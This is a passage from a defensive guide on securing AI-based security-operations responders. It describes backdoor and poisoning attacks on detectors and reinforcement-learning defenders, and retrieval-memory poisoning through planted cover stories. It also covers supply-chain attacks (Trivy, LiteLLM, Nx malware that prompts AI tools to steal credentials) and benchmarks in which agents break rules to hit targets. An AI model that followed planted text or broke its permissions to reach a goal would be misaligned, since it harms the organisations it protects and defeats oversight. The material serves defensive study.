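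Once the defender knows the likely trigger, they can repair the model in two ways. One is to delete or correct the training records that contain the trigger and retrain the model, which requires the original data. The other is to prune the model. The defender compares how its neurons respond to inputs with and without the trigger, switches off the neurons most closely tied to the trigger, and then briefly trains the model on clean data it has not seen before.

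Pruning nearly eliminated the backdoor at four of the five levels (last column of the table), but at 0.005% about a quarter of the triggered attacks still succeeded. The researchers note that this is the lowest level at which the original backdoor always worked, but they do not explain why pruning did worse there. All the results come from one dataset and one type of model.

### Why retraining can keep the poison alive

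Attacks and normal traffic change, so a detector becomes less accurate unless someone retrains it. Retraining from scratch on all past data is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers study continual learning, in which the model trains only on new data. A model trained this way tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the system mixes into every update.

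Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the danger of such a store in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. Their detector learned eight classes of traffic in four stages. Without a store, its final accuracy was 0.5%, because it classified almost everything as one of the attacks it had seen last. With a store containing 1% of the records from each class, it reached 99.5%.

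The researchers then gave the attacker write access to the store. In the first attack, they replaced every stored label with a wrong one, and accuracy fell to 0.5%, a drop any SOC would notice. In the second, they altered the packet timing in some stored records and labelled those records benign. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%, depending on the size of the store, but attacks with the same timing passed as benign 95% to 100% of the time.

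That range covers only six of the nine measurements. The other three exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a success rate. Ariffin and colleagues estimated the rate by dividing the extra mistakes by the number of newly altered records. Ordinary variation between models inflated some estimates, and triggers left in the test data from earlier rounds inflated others. The backdoor clearly worked, but its exact success rates are uncertain.

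The researchers warn that an attacker who corrupts the store once influences all future training. Their experiment did not test this, because the attack corrupted the store again after each stage. How long a single corruption lasts depends on how quickly the system replaces old examples. If each update replaced a random tenth of the store, about 35 of 100 poisoned records would remain after ten updates, and the model would have trained on those 35 every time.

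Backdoors that do not get this repetition can fade. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in image classifiers during the first of five tasks. All three became less effective as the models learned the later tasks, and their average success was about 75%. The comparison used two continual-learning methods that do not store real examples. One keeps no past data, and the other replays imitations that a second model generates. A SOC that replays the poisoned records therefore cannot rely on this fading.

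Guo and colleagues then designed a backdoor that survives later training. They found that the neurons most important to one task change little when the model learns later tasks. The weights of 200 such neurons moved by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons picked at random. So their attack puts the backdoor into the important neurons. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and learning method, it succeeded about 90% of the time on average and never less than 82%, even though all the training after the first task was clean. The attack also worked on text. A classifier of news posts learned to label hockey posts as baseball when they contained a certain baseball player's name, and the backdoor still worked 85% of the time after nine further tasks.

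This attack requires more than a few bad records. One version changes the code that calculates the model's errors during training, and the other requires control of the training for one whole task. An organisation is exposed mainly when it starts from someone else's code or model.

Another remedy for forgetting is to limit how much later training can change the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, argue that this also protects a backdoor, because the system cannot distinguish the backdoor's weights from the useful ones. The argument is plausible, but their experiment does not measure how long a backdoor survives. The experiment also poisoned about 20% of the normal training traffic, so it is a poor guide to how much poison an attacker needs.

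Removing the replay buffer is not enough either. Pawlak and colleagues studied methods that store no examples, and let the attacker corrupt the data for just one task with simple image damage such as blurring. The damage affected only the blurred classes when the model learned all tasks together, but it also made the model worse at earlier and later tasks when the model learned them in sequence.

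### Responders that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning responder learns from what it observes after each action and from the reward it receives, so an attacker could try to corrupt either one. However, *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) reported that nobody was yet using autonomous agents of this kind in practice.

Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) reported an early test in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*. Their defender protected a critical server in an emulated network of 100 machines. At each step, it could isolate a machine, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. When trained on unpoisoned data, it learned to save the server and keep 82 machines connected in the harder of two set-ups.

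The attacker tried to spoil this training with false reports about which machines were compromised. It knew roughly half of the network and could not see the defender's model, so it trained a substitute on the part it knew. It then used the substitute to choose the false reports that would make the best action look worst. In the strongest attack, it added up to four false reports per step, choosing from eight machines it could report as compromised and two it could report as clean. After this training, the defender lost the server in almost every run.

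The researchers' defence tries to undo the false reports by searching all the machines for the changes that would make the defender's preferred action look best, then correcting the training data accordingly. This reduced the share of runs in which the server was lost to less than 30% on average, even when the defender guessed the number of false reports wrong. But the search slows training considerably. Han and colleagues also gave the attacker an advantage that a real one might lack, because they picked the ten machines from trial runs in which the attacker could falsify reports from any machine it knew about.

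In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) consider direct tampering of this kind unrealistic. They argue that defenders can protect logs with encryption, and that an attacker strong enough to falsify logs and traffic widely would have little need to trick the AI. This seems right about healthy machines, because an intruder cannot easily make them report that they are compromised. But an intruder who controls a machine can often make it report that it is clean, and encryption does not prevent this.

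Molina-Markham and colleagues instead propose an attacker who controls some compromised machines and uses them only for things ordinary users do, such as copying files. These actions change the counts of transfers and failed connections that the defender learns from. The attacker first works out which counts would mislead the defender most, then which actions would probably produce them.

The researchers illustrated the danger in a ten-machine network where the defender could isolate machines or move them to a decoy network. The best configuration learned to lure a conventional attacker into the decoy. When the attacker added ordinary-looking actions during training, the same configuration never learned a suitable strategy, and the attacker stole the real data most of the time. The researchers present this as a simple example, and they tested the deception against only one learning algorithm.

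Burbano's *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper, assumes the attacker with the most access, one who has already compromised part of the defence agent and steers the rest. It uses formal analysis to identify the parts whose compromise would help an attacker most, which a defender should protect first.

Han et al. and Molina-Markham et al. describe attackers who must act while the agent is learning. Such attackers cannot reach an agent that trains entirely in a simulator, at least until its owner lets it keep learning in the live network or adjusts the simulator to match recorded traffic.

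### Memory and retrieved documents

A responder built on a language model can learn without retraining by saving a note about each finished case. When a new alert arrives, it searches for notes on similar cases and adds them to the model's input. It may search internal documents and threat reports in the same way.

This lets an attacker use a cover story twice. Suppose an intruder runs a harmless debugging tool on a web server and leaves a log entry saying that the site's engineers approved it. The responder believes the entry, closes the case and saves a note that the tool is authorised on web servers. A month later, the intruder uses the same tool to steal credentials. The search finds the note, which now states the claim in the responder's own words, with no sign that it came from an outsider. Ghostjacking exploited the same kind of trust between two agents.

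The percentages measured on detectors don't apply to this attack, because a detector's behaviour depends on millions of records, while a language model reads only the few notes that best match the current case. One false note among ten million could be enough if it matches closely, and the attacker can improve the match by making the first incident resemble the planned one. If the responder in Canale's tests had saved its verdicts, each case that the adaptive attacker hid from it could have become a precedent for the next.

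On the other hand, people can read a note and delete it, which they cannot do with a backdoor spread across a model's weights. Deletion is much easier if each note links to the log entries behind it, so that staff who discover a false entry can find every note that relied on it. A SOC can also let the responder use unconfirmed notes as leads but not as grounds for closing a case. The responder in the example would then have to check the ticketing system for the engineers' approval, even if it had seen the tool before.

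Retrieved documents need similar care. A threat report or feed entry can contain a false claim as easily as a log can, and the responder may give it more weight because it looks like reference material.

### Defences and their gaps

Provenance records for each training example and its label would expose an attacker who rewrites a replay buffer, as in the test by Ariffin and colleagues, unless the attacker could also rewrite those records. Provenance records do not show whether an example was misleading from the start, because traffic that an attacker actually sent has a genuine origin. Agent-Lock scores sources by their past accuracy, but an attacker can still build up trust by submitting honest data, as described earlier.

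Provenance is more useful after someone discovers the poisoning, because the defender can use it to find other records from the same source. Deleting those records does not remove what the model has already learned from them, so the defender also has to repair the model or restore a version from before the poisoning.

Another defence limits how much data any one source can contribute. This works against indiscriminate poisoning, which needs a lot of bad data, but it looks weak against backdoors. In a dataset of ten million records, a limit of 0.1% would still allow one source to contribute 10,000, which is 20 times the number that gave certain success in the password-guessing test. To keep every source below 100 records, the defender would need more than 100,000 sources. An attacker can also rent many addresses to appear as many sources.

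The limit should apply to each update as well as to the whole collection. Pawlak and colleagues point out that most filters for poisoned data assume that only a small part of the data is bad. In continual learning, an update may be so small that one supplier provides all of it. If that supplier's data is poisoned, the filter treats the poisoned records as normal.

A trusted hold-out set consists of carefully labelled examples that the model never trains on. Testing each new version on it would have revealed the flipped labels in the replay buffer at once. It probably would not have revealed the backdoor, because the hold-out set does not contain the trigger. With the smallest store, the backdoor lowered accuracy only from 99.95% to 99.92%.

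Averaging the results for each type of attack, so that rare types count as much as common ones, gives a somewhat stronger signal. This average fell from 0.996 to 0.968 with the smallest store and to 0.893 with the largest, but Ariffin and colleagues think staff could easily dismiss such a fall as noise. The set also goes out of date, and adding new attacks to keep it useful gives the attacker another place to plant examples.

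Comparing the model with a clean baseline can reveal a trigger that is absent from the hold-out set. But the defender needs some data known to be clean, and the method fails if that data has been poisoned too. If the trusted data is old, the two models will also differ because normal traffic has changed. The search changes one feature at a time, so it may miss a trigger that works only when several features change together.

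An attacker who controls training can also train the model to evade such tests. When Guo and colleagues adjusted their attack to evade two published backdoor defences for image models, its success rate fell only from 90% to between 88% and 89.5%. An attacker who can only plant records would find this much harder.

The last defence is to delay learning from an incident until evidence from outside the responder has confirmed what happened. This would stop a cover story from becoming a training label or a saved note on the day it first fools the responder. But analysts rarely reopen closed cases, so most verdicts that an incident was harmless would never be confirmed. Waiting for a fixed period instead is risky, because the espionage intruders in Mandiant's investigations typically went unnoticed for months. After a 30-day wait, the responder would accept much of their traffic as normal.

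Delay also leaves the detector without examples of a new attack when they would be most useful. In the meantime, the SOC can write a temporary rule for that attack. Staff can read the rule, limit it to a few machines, and delete it if the incident turns out to have been staged.

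## Protecting the responder's software, models and credentials

Poisoned data and planted cover stories work only if the model reaches the wrong conclusion, but an attacker who takes over the responder's software or credentials can bypass the model. There are six main ways to do this.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| A software library inside the responder | Running code, and every secret that code can read | Fixed versions, and few secrets in any one process |
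| A tool connector | The data passing through it, and the chance to alter that data | Review before installation, and narrow permissions |
| A model file | A backdoor or, in some file formats, running code | A format without code, a signature and testing |
| An account at a vendor | Access to every customer the account can reach | Vendor permissions that the customer can limit and revoke |
| A token | Whatever the token allows until it expires | A short life and narrow permissions |
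| The machine the responder runs on | Its memory, disk and tokens, and the power to switch it off | Isolation from the network it defends |

Connectors are risky because they can read everything the agent sends through them. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes a counterfeit connector for the email service Postmark that forwarded users' emails to an attacker. Genuine connectors can also be unsafe. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes a database connector whose read-only mode could be bypassed. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times, although the bypass had been public for over a year.

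A model file is mostly a long list of numbers, but some formats, including Python's pickle, can also contain code that runs when a program opens the file. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, remove that danger, but the numbers themselves can still hide a backdoor, such as one planted through poisoned training data.

Attackers may also be able to reach the responder's machine through the virtualization layer beneath it. CrowdStrike describes how the criminal group Scattered Spider shut down a virtual machine that served as a domain controller, attached its disk to another virtual machine that had no security software, and copied the password database. In one 2025 intrusion, the group did this within three hours of getting in and touched only one monitored machine. A responder that runs on the company's ordinary virtual machines could lose its stored credentials in the same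 way.

### The Trivy compromise

In 2026, attackers combined several of these routes, starting with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software flaws. Many development teams run Trivy in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish new versions of their software. Like a responder, it is trusted and runs close to valuable credentials.

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub pipeline and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). StepSecurity (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous bot, which used the token to make the project private and delete its releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. But Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, attributes it to TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the later stages of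 the attack. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) claims that the pipeline scanner poutine had identified the misconfiguration months earlier.

Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it missed some and did not revoke the old ones all at once. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) points out that an attacker with an old token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials.

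The attackers returned on 19 March and moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub component to malicious code, copying the author names, dates and descriptions of the original changes. Pipelines usually refer to a tool by a tag, which the tool's owner can move to different code, so pipelines that had used the same version for years now ran the attackers' code. The attackers also used one of Aqua's service accounts to make its release automation publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

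The malicious component collected cloud keys, passwords and tokens and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua identified the attack about three hours after it began, though some of the altered tags stayed available for almost 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers got in again and published two more malicious versions.

One victim, the European Commission, received the bad version through its normal software updates. According to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March and used it to create a second key under an existing user. The Commission's security operations centre received the first alerts on 24 March and shut off the access the next day. The attackers copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to the websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's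 hosting service.

The attack also reached software that AI agents use. LiteLLM is a library and gateway through which programs send requests to language models from different providers. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of it, which were available for about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the people who run the company behind LiteLLM, gives three causes: the company's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing new releases were stored permanently in that environment.

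SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK estimates the LiteLLM attack affected 2,500 organisations. That figure is for organisations reconstructed as exposed, not confirmed break-ins. Otto reports that investigators estimate the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed more than 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP on 26 August.

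Aqua deleted the malicious releases, restored the tags and hired outside investigators. Writing for the project, itaysk (2026) apologised in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* for failing to protect the supply chain and described a full credential reset, a hardened release process and a gradual return to normal work. Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products, which it builds in a separate system with separate secrets. It adds new Trivy code to them only after a delay and a security review.

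### The 90 organisations in CrowdStrike's report

A CrowdStrike announcement refers to malicious prompts in "GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" in 2025, but does not describe the tools as security tools. Some headlines nonetheless suggest that attackers have already taken over AI security tools on a large scale. One example is OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, which uses CrowdStrike's number.

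In August 2025, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Once installed, the code prompted AI command-line tools already on the victim's machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded at more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code, but it does not report how many of them had such an AI tool installed or how many lost anything.

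The tools were therefore general AI assistants of the kind programmers use, and the attacker reached them through a malicious dependency rather than through text in a log. The finding is good evidence that attackers use the software supply chain to reach AI tools, but weak evidence about attacks on responders. In a case elsewhere in the report that is closer to an attack on a responder, an attacker hid text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious messages. CrowdStrike says such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale.

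### Signatures, fixed versions and inventories

To sign a file, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is unchanged and that the signer held the private key. This works for programs, sets of detection rules and model files.

A valid signature does not show that the contents are safe, or that the right person controlled the software that signed them. Endor Labs' *pyxcp 0.31.1 Malware* describes a malicious release of a Python library that carried a valid attestation, a signed statement of where a file was built. The attacker had taken over the maintainer's GitHub account, and the project automatically built and published every change to its main code without review. The attestation correctly showed that the project's own system had built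 the files. A signature from Aqua's release automation on Trivy 0.69.4 would also have been genuine.

A signature could have helped more in the attack on LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers apparently bypassed the normal build process and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, the public library of Python code. If the project had signed its releases with a key stored elsewhere, users who checked the signature would have rejected those versions. After the attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run packages of the software.

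Organisations can also refer to a component by its hash instead of its version label, so that moving the label has no effect. BoostSecurity lists Trivy images referenced by hash as unaffected. Aqua now calls this the only reliable protection for its GitHub components, because GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions.

Another precaution is to wait before installing new versions. A one-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM versions and Trivy 0.69.4, which their publishers removed within hours. It would not have stopped the moved tags if the pipeline judged age by the version's date, because those versions appeared to be years old. Waiting also delays urgent fixes. Neither a hash nor a signature protects against an authentic update that contains a serious mistake.

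An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, lists every library and version in a product, including the libraries that other libraries bring in. Many LiteLLM users, for example, had it only because an agent framework depended on it. The inventory lets a SOC find out within minutes whether it runs an affected version, but does not prevent an attack.

For a responder, the inventory should also cover model files, connectors and the tools that build and test the system. Trivy was not part of LiteLLM's product, so a list of what LiteLLM shipped would have omitted the component that caused the breach. CERT-EU therefore recommends an inventory of everything a build pipeline depends on.

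### Credentials, isolation and records

Permanent credentials made the Trivy attack much more damaging because the malware could send them to the attackers for later use. WaterISAC's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2026) relays the FBI's warning that stolen credentials can stay useful long after the first break-in. A responder can instead request, for each task, a token that expires after, for example, 15 minutes. This limits the damage from a stolen token but does little against malicious code still running inside the responder, which can keep requesting new ones.

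A credential's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. The people who attacked the Commission used one key to create another, so a responder's identities should not be able to create credentials, widen their own permissions or turn off logging.

The responder should also have separate identities for reading and acting. In the React2Shell example, the model's process would have an identity that can only search the SIEM, and the action gate would have the one that can isolate the web server. A malicious library in the model's process could then steal logs and send the gate false proposals, but could not isolate anything by itself. The two identities have to be on separate machines or in strictly separated processes. LiteLLM's pipeline had different passwords for different jobs, but one compromised step could read them all.

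Isolation should also cover the login system. If staff sign in to the responder with their ordinary company accounts, an intruder who takes over the domain controller can sign in too. Separate administrator accounts and separate hardware make this harder. The responder cannot be completely isolated because it needs connections to the machines it protects, but it can be restricted to accepting data from the log collectors and sending commands through the gate.

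A list of permitted outside addresses limits where malicious code can send stolen data. The Trivy malware first tried a web address that resembled Aqua's, which such a list would block. If that failed, it tried to create a public project in the victim's GitHub account and upload the data there. A list that permits GitHub would not stop this.

Finally, the SOC needs a record of the responder's actions that the responder cannot change. In the first Trivy breach, the attacker used the stolen token to delete releases, and in the second, the attackers forged the history of their changes. Investigators could recognise the forgeries partly because GitHub had signed the original changes, while the forged ones were unsigned. Some were also dated 2021 or 2022 even though they built on code from March 2026.

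The gate should immediately send each record to storage where the responder's identities can add entries but not alter or delete them. Each record can include the hash of the previous one, so that a missing or altered entry breaks the chain. The firewall and endpoint tools should also keep their own records. If the firewall's records show a command that the gate never recorded, someone has probably used the credentials without going through the gate.

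A log that records only actions may not reveal an attack. Park notes that an agent misled by planted text uses its own credentials and approved tools, so the log shows routine operations. Each log entry should therefore also include the evidence the model read and the software and model versions in use.

### Hosted and self-hosted models

Many responders send their evidence to a language model that another company runs. The evidence can include staff names, internal addresses, customer data and sometimes passwords, so the organisation depends on the provider to protect material that an intruder would want. Replacing names and addresses with consistent labels, as AIOpsShield does with text from outsiders, reduces how much sensitive data the provider receives but also removes some of the evidence.

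A hosted model may also be unavailable during an incident. The provider can have an outage, and a company that disconnects from the internet to stop a theft loses access to the model. The provider's safety filters may reject the logs, as happened to Hugging Face.

An organisation can avoid these problems by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines. This keeps the logs inside the organisation and removes the provider's filters. But the organisation must then buy enough hardware for its busiest day, secure the model server and test the model itself. The tests should include planted commands, which the open-weight Llama 3.3 often followed in Shah's study.

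Self-hosting does not remove the supply-chain risk either. The March attack affected organisations that installed the newest version of LiteLLM from PyPI during those 40 minutes. It did not affect customers of LiteLLM's cloud service, or organisations that ran the official Docker image, because the image pinned the versions of its components.

Many SOCs would probably do best with a hosted model for ordinary work and a smaller self-hosted one for the most sensitive logs and for times when the hosted model is down or refuses a request. Staff need to test the backup regularly on past incidents to find its weaknesses before they have to rely on it. The gateway that switches between models also needs protection, because it may hold the access keys for every provider.

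### When the responder itself is suspect

Cutting off a responder is a containment decision, so the usual threshold applies. Suppose a day without the responder would cost $50,000 in extra work and slower response, while leaving a compromised one running would cost $5 million. The SOC should then cut it off once the probability of compromise exceeds about 1%. A report that one of its libraries was malicious at a time when the responder updated itself would easily raise the probability above that.

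If staff suspect that the responder is compromised, they should disable its identities in the firewall, endpoint tools and cloud accounts, because it may ignore an instruction to stop. If it has separate identities for reading and acting, they can disable the ones for acting first. They should disable the ones for reading soon after, since an attacker could use them to follow the investigation. They should also copy the disk and memory of the responder's machine as evidence before rebuilding it.

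Staff should next replace the credentials, revoking all the old ones before issuing any new ones. Trivy shows why this order matters. Staff should do the work from a machine the responder could never reach, and replace every secret the responder could read, such as passwords that appeared in logs, as well as its own tokens. They also need to look for credentials the attacker created, like the second key in the Commission's account.

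They can then rebuild the responder from components they have checked. LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the source code to find out which were clean. Restoring a recent backup is quicker, but it may already contain the malicious code.

The review of past actions should start from the earliest date the attacker could have got in, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. Reviewers should first check lasting changes, such as addresses the responder allowed, accounts it re-enabled and detection rules it switched off, because the attacker may still be exploiting them. They should also check cases the responder closed without acting, and any notes or training labels it saved from those cases.

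Meanwhile, the original intrusion may still be under way, and may be why someone attacked the responder. Analysts need emergency accounts, direct access to the logs and a few fixed playbooks that work without the responder. The endpoint software's automatic blocking can handle the fastest attacks, provided it does not share the responder's credentials. After the rebuild, the SOC can restore the responder's powers in stages, starting with reading logs, then proposing actions for approval, and finally acting without it.

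## Retraining a responder and releasing updates

Ordinary updates need some of the same caution as restoring a compromised responder, and they happen much more often. A SOC can't avoid them, because attacks change, trained models go out of date and vendors withdraw old versions. An update can also do harm even when no attacker is involved, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in July 2024.

### Six parts that change separately

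A responder built on a language model has at least six parts that may be changed, often by different people on different schedules. A small change to one part can make earlier tests of the whole system misleading.

| Part | A small change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rules | A rule starts to match more events | False alarms use up the responder's action budget before a real attack |
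| Model weights | Retraining on last month's traffic | The detector forgets an older attack |
| Vendor's base model | A new version behind the same name | The report's format changes and the gate rejects it |
| Prompts and playbooks | A request for an exact report becomes a request for a brief review | Planted text works that previously failed, as in Nakajima's tests |
| Tool permissions | The responder loses access to one log | Its searches find nothing and it closes a real attack |
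| Gate policies | An action no longer needs approval | Mistakes that a person used to catch now take effect |

The danger from lost permissions is easy to overlook because removing access normally makes a system safer. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of logs through a working SIEM and had language-model agents decide which of 1,247 alerts to close. They compared five common ways of organising an investigation, all with the same model and search tools. When the searches returned no records, four of the five closed at least 88% of the alerts that came from real attacks. The agents often treated an empty result as evidence that nothing had happened, and an agent that had lost permission to read the right log would get the same empty result.

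The instructions around the model also affected the scores. The researchers measured each method by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real attacks found with the share of escalated alerts that are real. The five methods scored between 0.371 and 0.744, while a sixth using the same model scored 0.958. In the sixth method, one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. Web scanning caused 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the methods detect quieter intrusions.

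A SOC should therefore give the combination a single version number and test it as a unit. If one team changes the prompt and another changes the gate policy in the same week, and each tests only its own change, neither test covers the deployed system.

### When a vendor replaces the model

A company that hosts a responder's language model can also replace it. Tsegai and colleagues ran their best procedure on several base models, and the models' F1 scores on 300 alerts ranged from 0.098 to 0.952. Although this test compared different models, a newer version of the same model can also behave differently.

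In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how well a passage answers a search query, keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the model version. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new model versions on 40 tasks in which an agent can reach its performance target by breaking a rule.

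| Study | Change of model | Measure | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, first prompt | GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Exact agreement with human graders | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, second prompt | GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Exact agreement with human graders | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| Rule-breaking benchmark | Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | Runs with serious rule-breaking | 40.0% | 62.8% |
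| Rule-breaking benchmark | GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | Runs with serious rule-breaking | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Rule-breaking benchmark | Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Runs with serious rule-breaking | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The same model replacement worsened results with one of Yu and colleagues' prompts and improved them with the other, so a vendor's general claim that a model has improved does little to predict its effect on a particular responder. Random variation probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests three times, the agreement rates had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points.

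In the rule-breaking benchmark, five of nine model families improved and four got worse. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. Four of the tested models assigned the scores, and no human checked them. The result still matters for a responder, which may face a similar conflict between stopping an intruder and staying within its permissions.

More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting planted text either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of injection attacks on AI agents, the attacks compromised GPT-5 26.3% of the time, the much smaller GPT-5-Nano 8.4% and the later GPT-5.4 12.6%. An upgrade can also disrupt software built around the old model. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AstaBench, in which a stronger model modestly improved a general agent but made several specialised agents worse.

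An update can improve a model's average performance and still introduce new mistakes. When Yu and colleagues moved from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 3.5, overall agreement rose, but 5.7% of judgments went from right to wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a sign that would identify these errors in advance, such as the new model reporting low confidence. No single sign worked across all the tasks and updates, so a SOC has to rerun its own cases on the new model.

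An organization whose responder runs on another company's model may not know when the model has changed and the responder needs retesting. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models over the internet. All nine publish version names, but only five document a way to stay on a fixed version, and only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it to newer models. None of the nine gives outsiders enough information to verify that the model they receive is the one used in the published safety tests.

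Requesting a specific model version avoids announced changes, though the provider may still alter safety filters or other software around the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider made a silent change, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation in the model's output. A SOC can distinguish the two by running each of a small set of known cases several times a day and watching for a lasting shift in the results.

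Fixed versions of hosted models are eventually retired. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts their usual life at 12 to 18 months and recommends treating the move to a successor as a full release. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending an agent as soon as its model changes, until it passes a new validation. Suspending a responder leaves the network less protected, so a SOC could instead let it investigate and propose actions for a person to approve.

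### From a trigger to a tested version

The table sets out one way to take an update from the first sign that it is needed to full release.

| Step | What must be true before the next step |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff can name the problem, such as missed attacks or the retirement of a model |
| Data and labels | Staff know where each example came from, and independent evidence supports its label |
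| Training | Staff can rebuild the new version from recorded data, code and settings |
| Replay of past incidents | The new version misses no critical case that the old one caught, and staff have examined every changed outcome |
| Attack tests | The whole system resists attacks at least as well as before |
| Signing | The signature covers the exact combination that passed the tests |
| Staged rollout | Each group has run the update long enough without crossing a limit set in advance |
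| Monitoring | Results remain within those limits, and a named person receives the alarm if they don't |
| Rollback | Staff have practised returning to the old version and know which protections it lacks |

A common trigger for retraining is drift, a change over time in normal activity or attacks that makes a trained model less accurate. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) describes an automatic version of this trigger for a detector of attacks on optical fibre networks. The detector collects measurements in batches of, for example, 100 and checks its accuracy on each batch before learning from it. If accuracy falls below a threshold such as 90%, the system replaces some of the harmless examples with stored examples of past attacks, until attacks make up half the batch. When an old attack returned, this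 cut the average time to adapt by 37%.

The method assumes that someone supplies correct labels, including for attacks the detector missed. If nobody notices an intrusion, its records count as harmless and the measured accuracy stays high. Overall accuracy can also be high when the detector misses every attack. In a batch with 95 harmless records and five attacks, a detector that misses all five is still 95% accurate and would not trip a 90% threshold.

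A SOC should therefore measure missed attacks separately. It can get reliable labels by regularly running harmless imitations of known attacks on its own network, because it knows when each one took place. Changes in the number of alerts, or in the share that the responder closes, give an earlier warning of a failing detector and don't require labels. But a new business application could also cause these changes, so the SOC should investigate them. They should not trigger retraining automatically, because an attacker could cause the change and supply the new training data at the same time.

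Retraining data has to balance recent examples, which reflect current attacks, against old ones, which keep the model from forgetting earlier attacks. The defences against poisoning apply to both. The replay also needs its own set of confirmed incidents held out from training, or it will mostly measure how well the model remembers its training data.

### Replaying past incidents

In a regression replay, the SOC runs the old and new versions on the same past cases and compares their actions. The archive must contain the full logs, not only the entries the old version read, because the new version may search for different entries. Tsegai and colleagues solved this by loading all the recorded logs into a SIEM that each agent could search freely.

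*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same case

Suppose the old and new versions each close 900 of the same 1,000 past alerts and escalate the other 100. The new version may still have closed 20 alerts that the old one escalated and escalated 20 that the old one closed. The versions then disagree on 40 of the 1,000 alerts, so D is 4%. Someone needs to read all 40 cases, starting with the 20 that only the new version closed, because those could include a missed attack.

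A change may be an improvement, since updates are often meant to fix errors. D can also be zero even when something has changed. For example, both versions might isolate a server, but not the same one, so the comparison should include the target as well as the type of action. Language models also vary from run to run. Two of Tsegai and colleagues' runs had equal totals but disagreed on two alerts. The SOC can run the old version twice to get a baseline for this variation.

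Testing needs both a frozen set of cases and a fresh one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures, which the system reruns automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the documents it retrieves change. This allows a fair comparison with earlier versions. *RADE* adds a fresh set that reflects new conditions, which makes it harder to tune the responder to known test cases.

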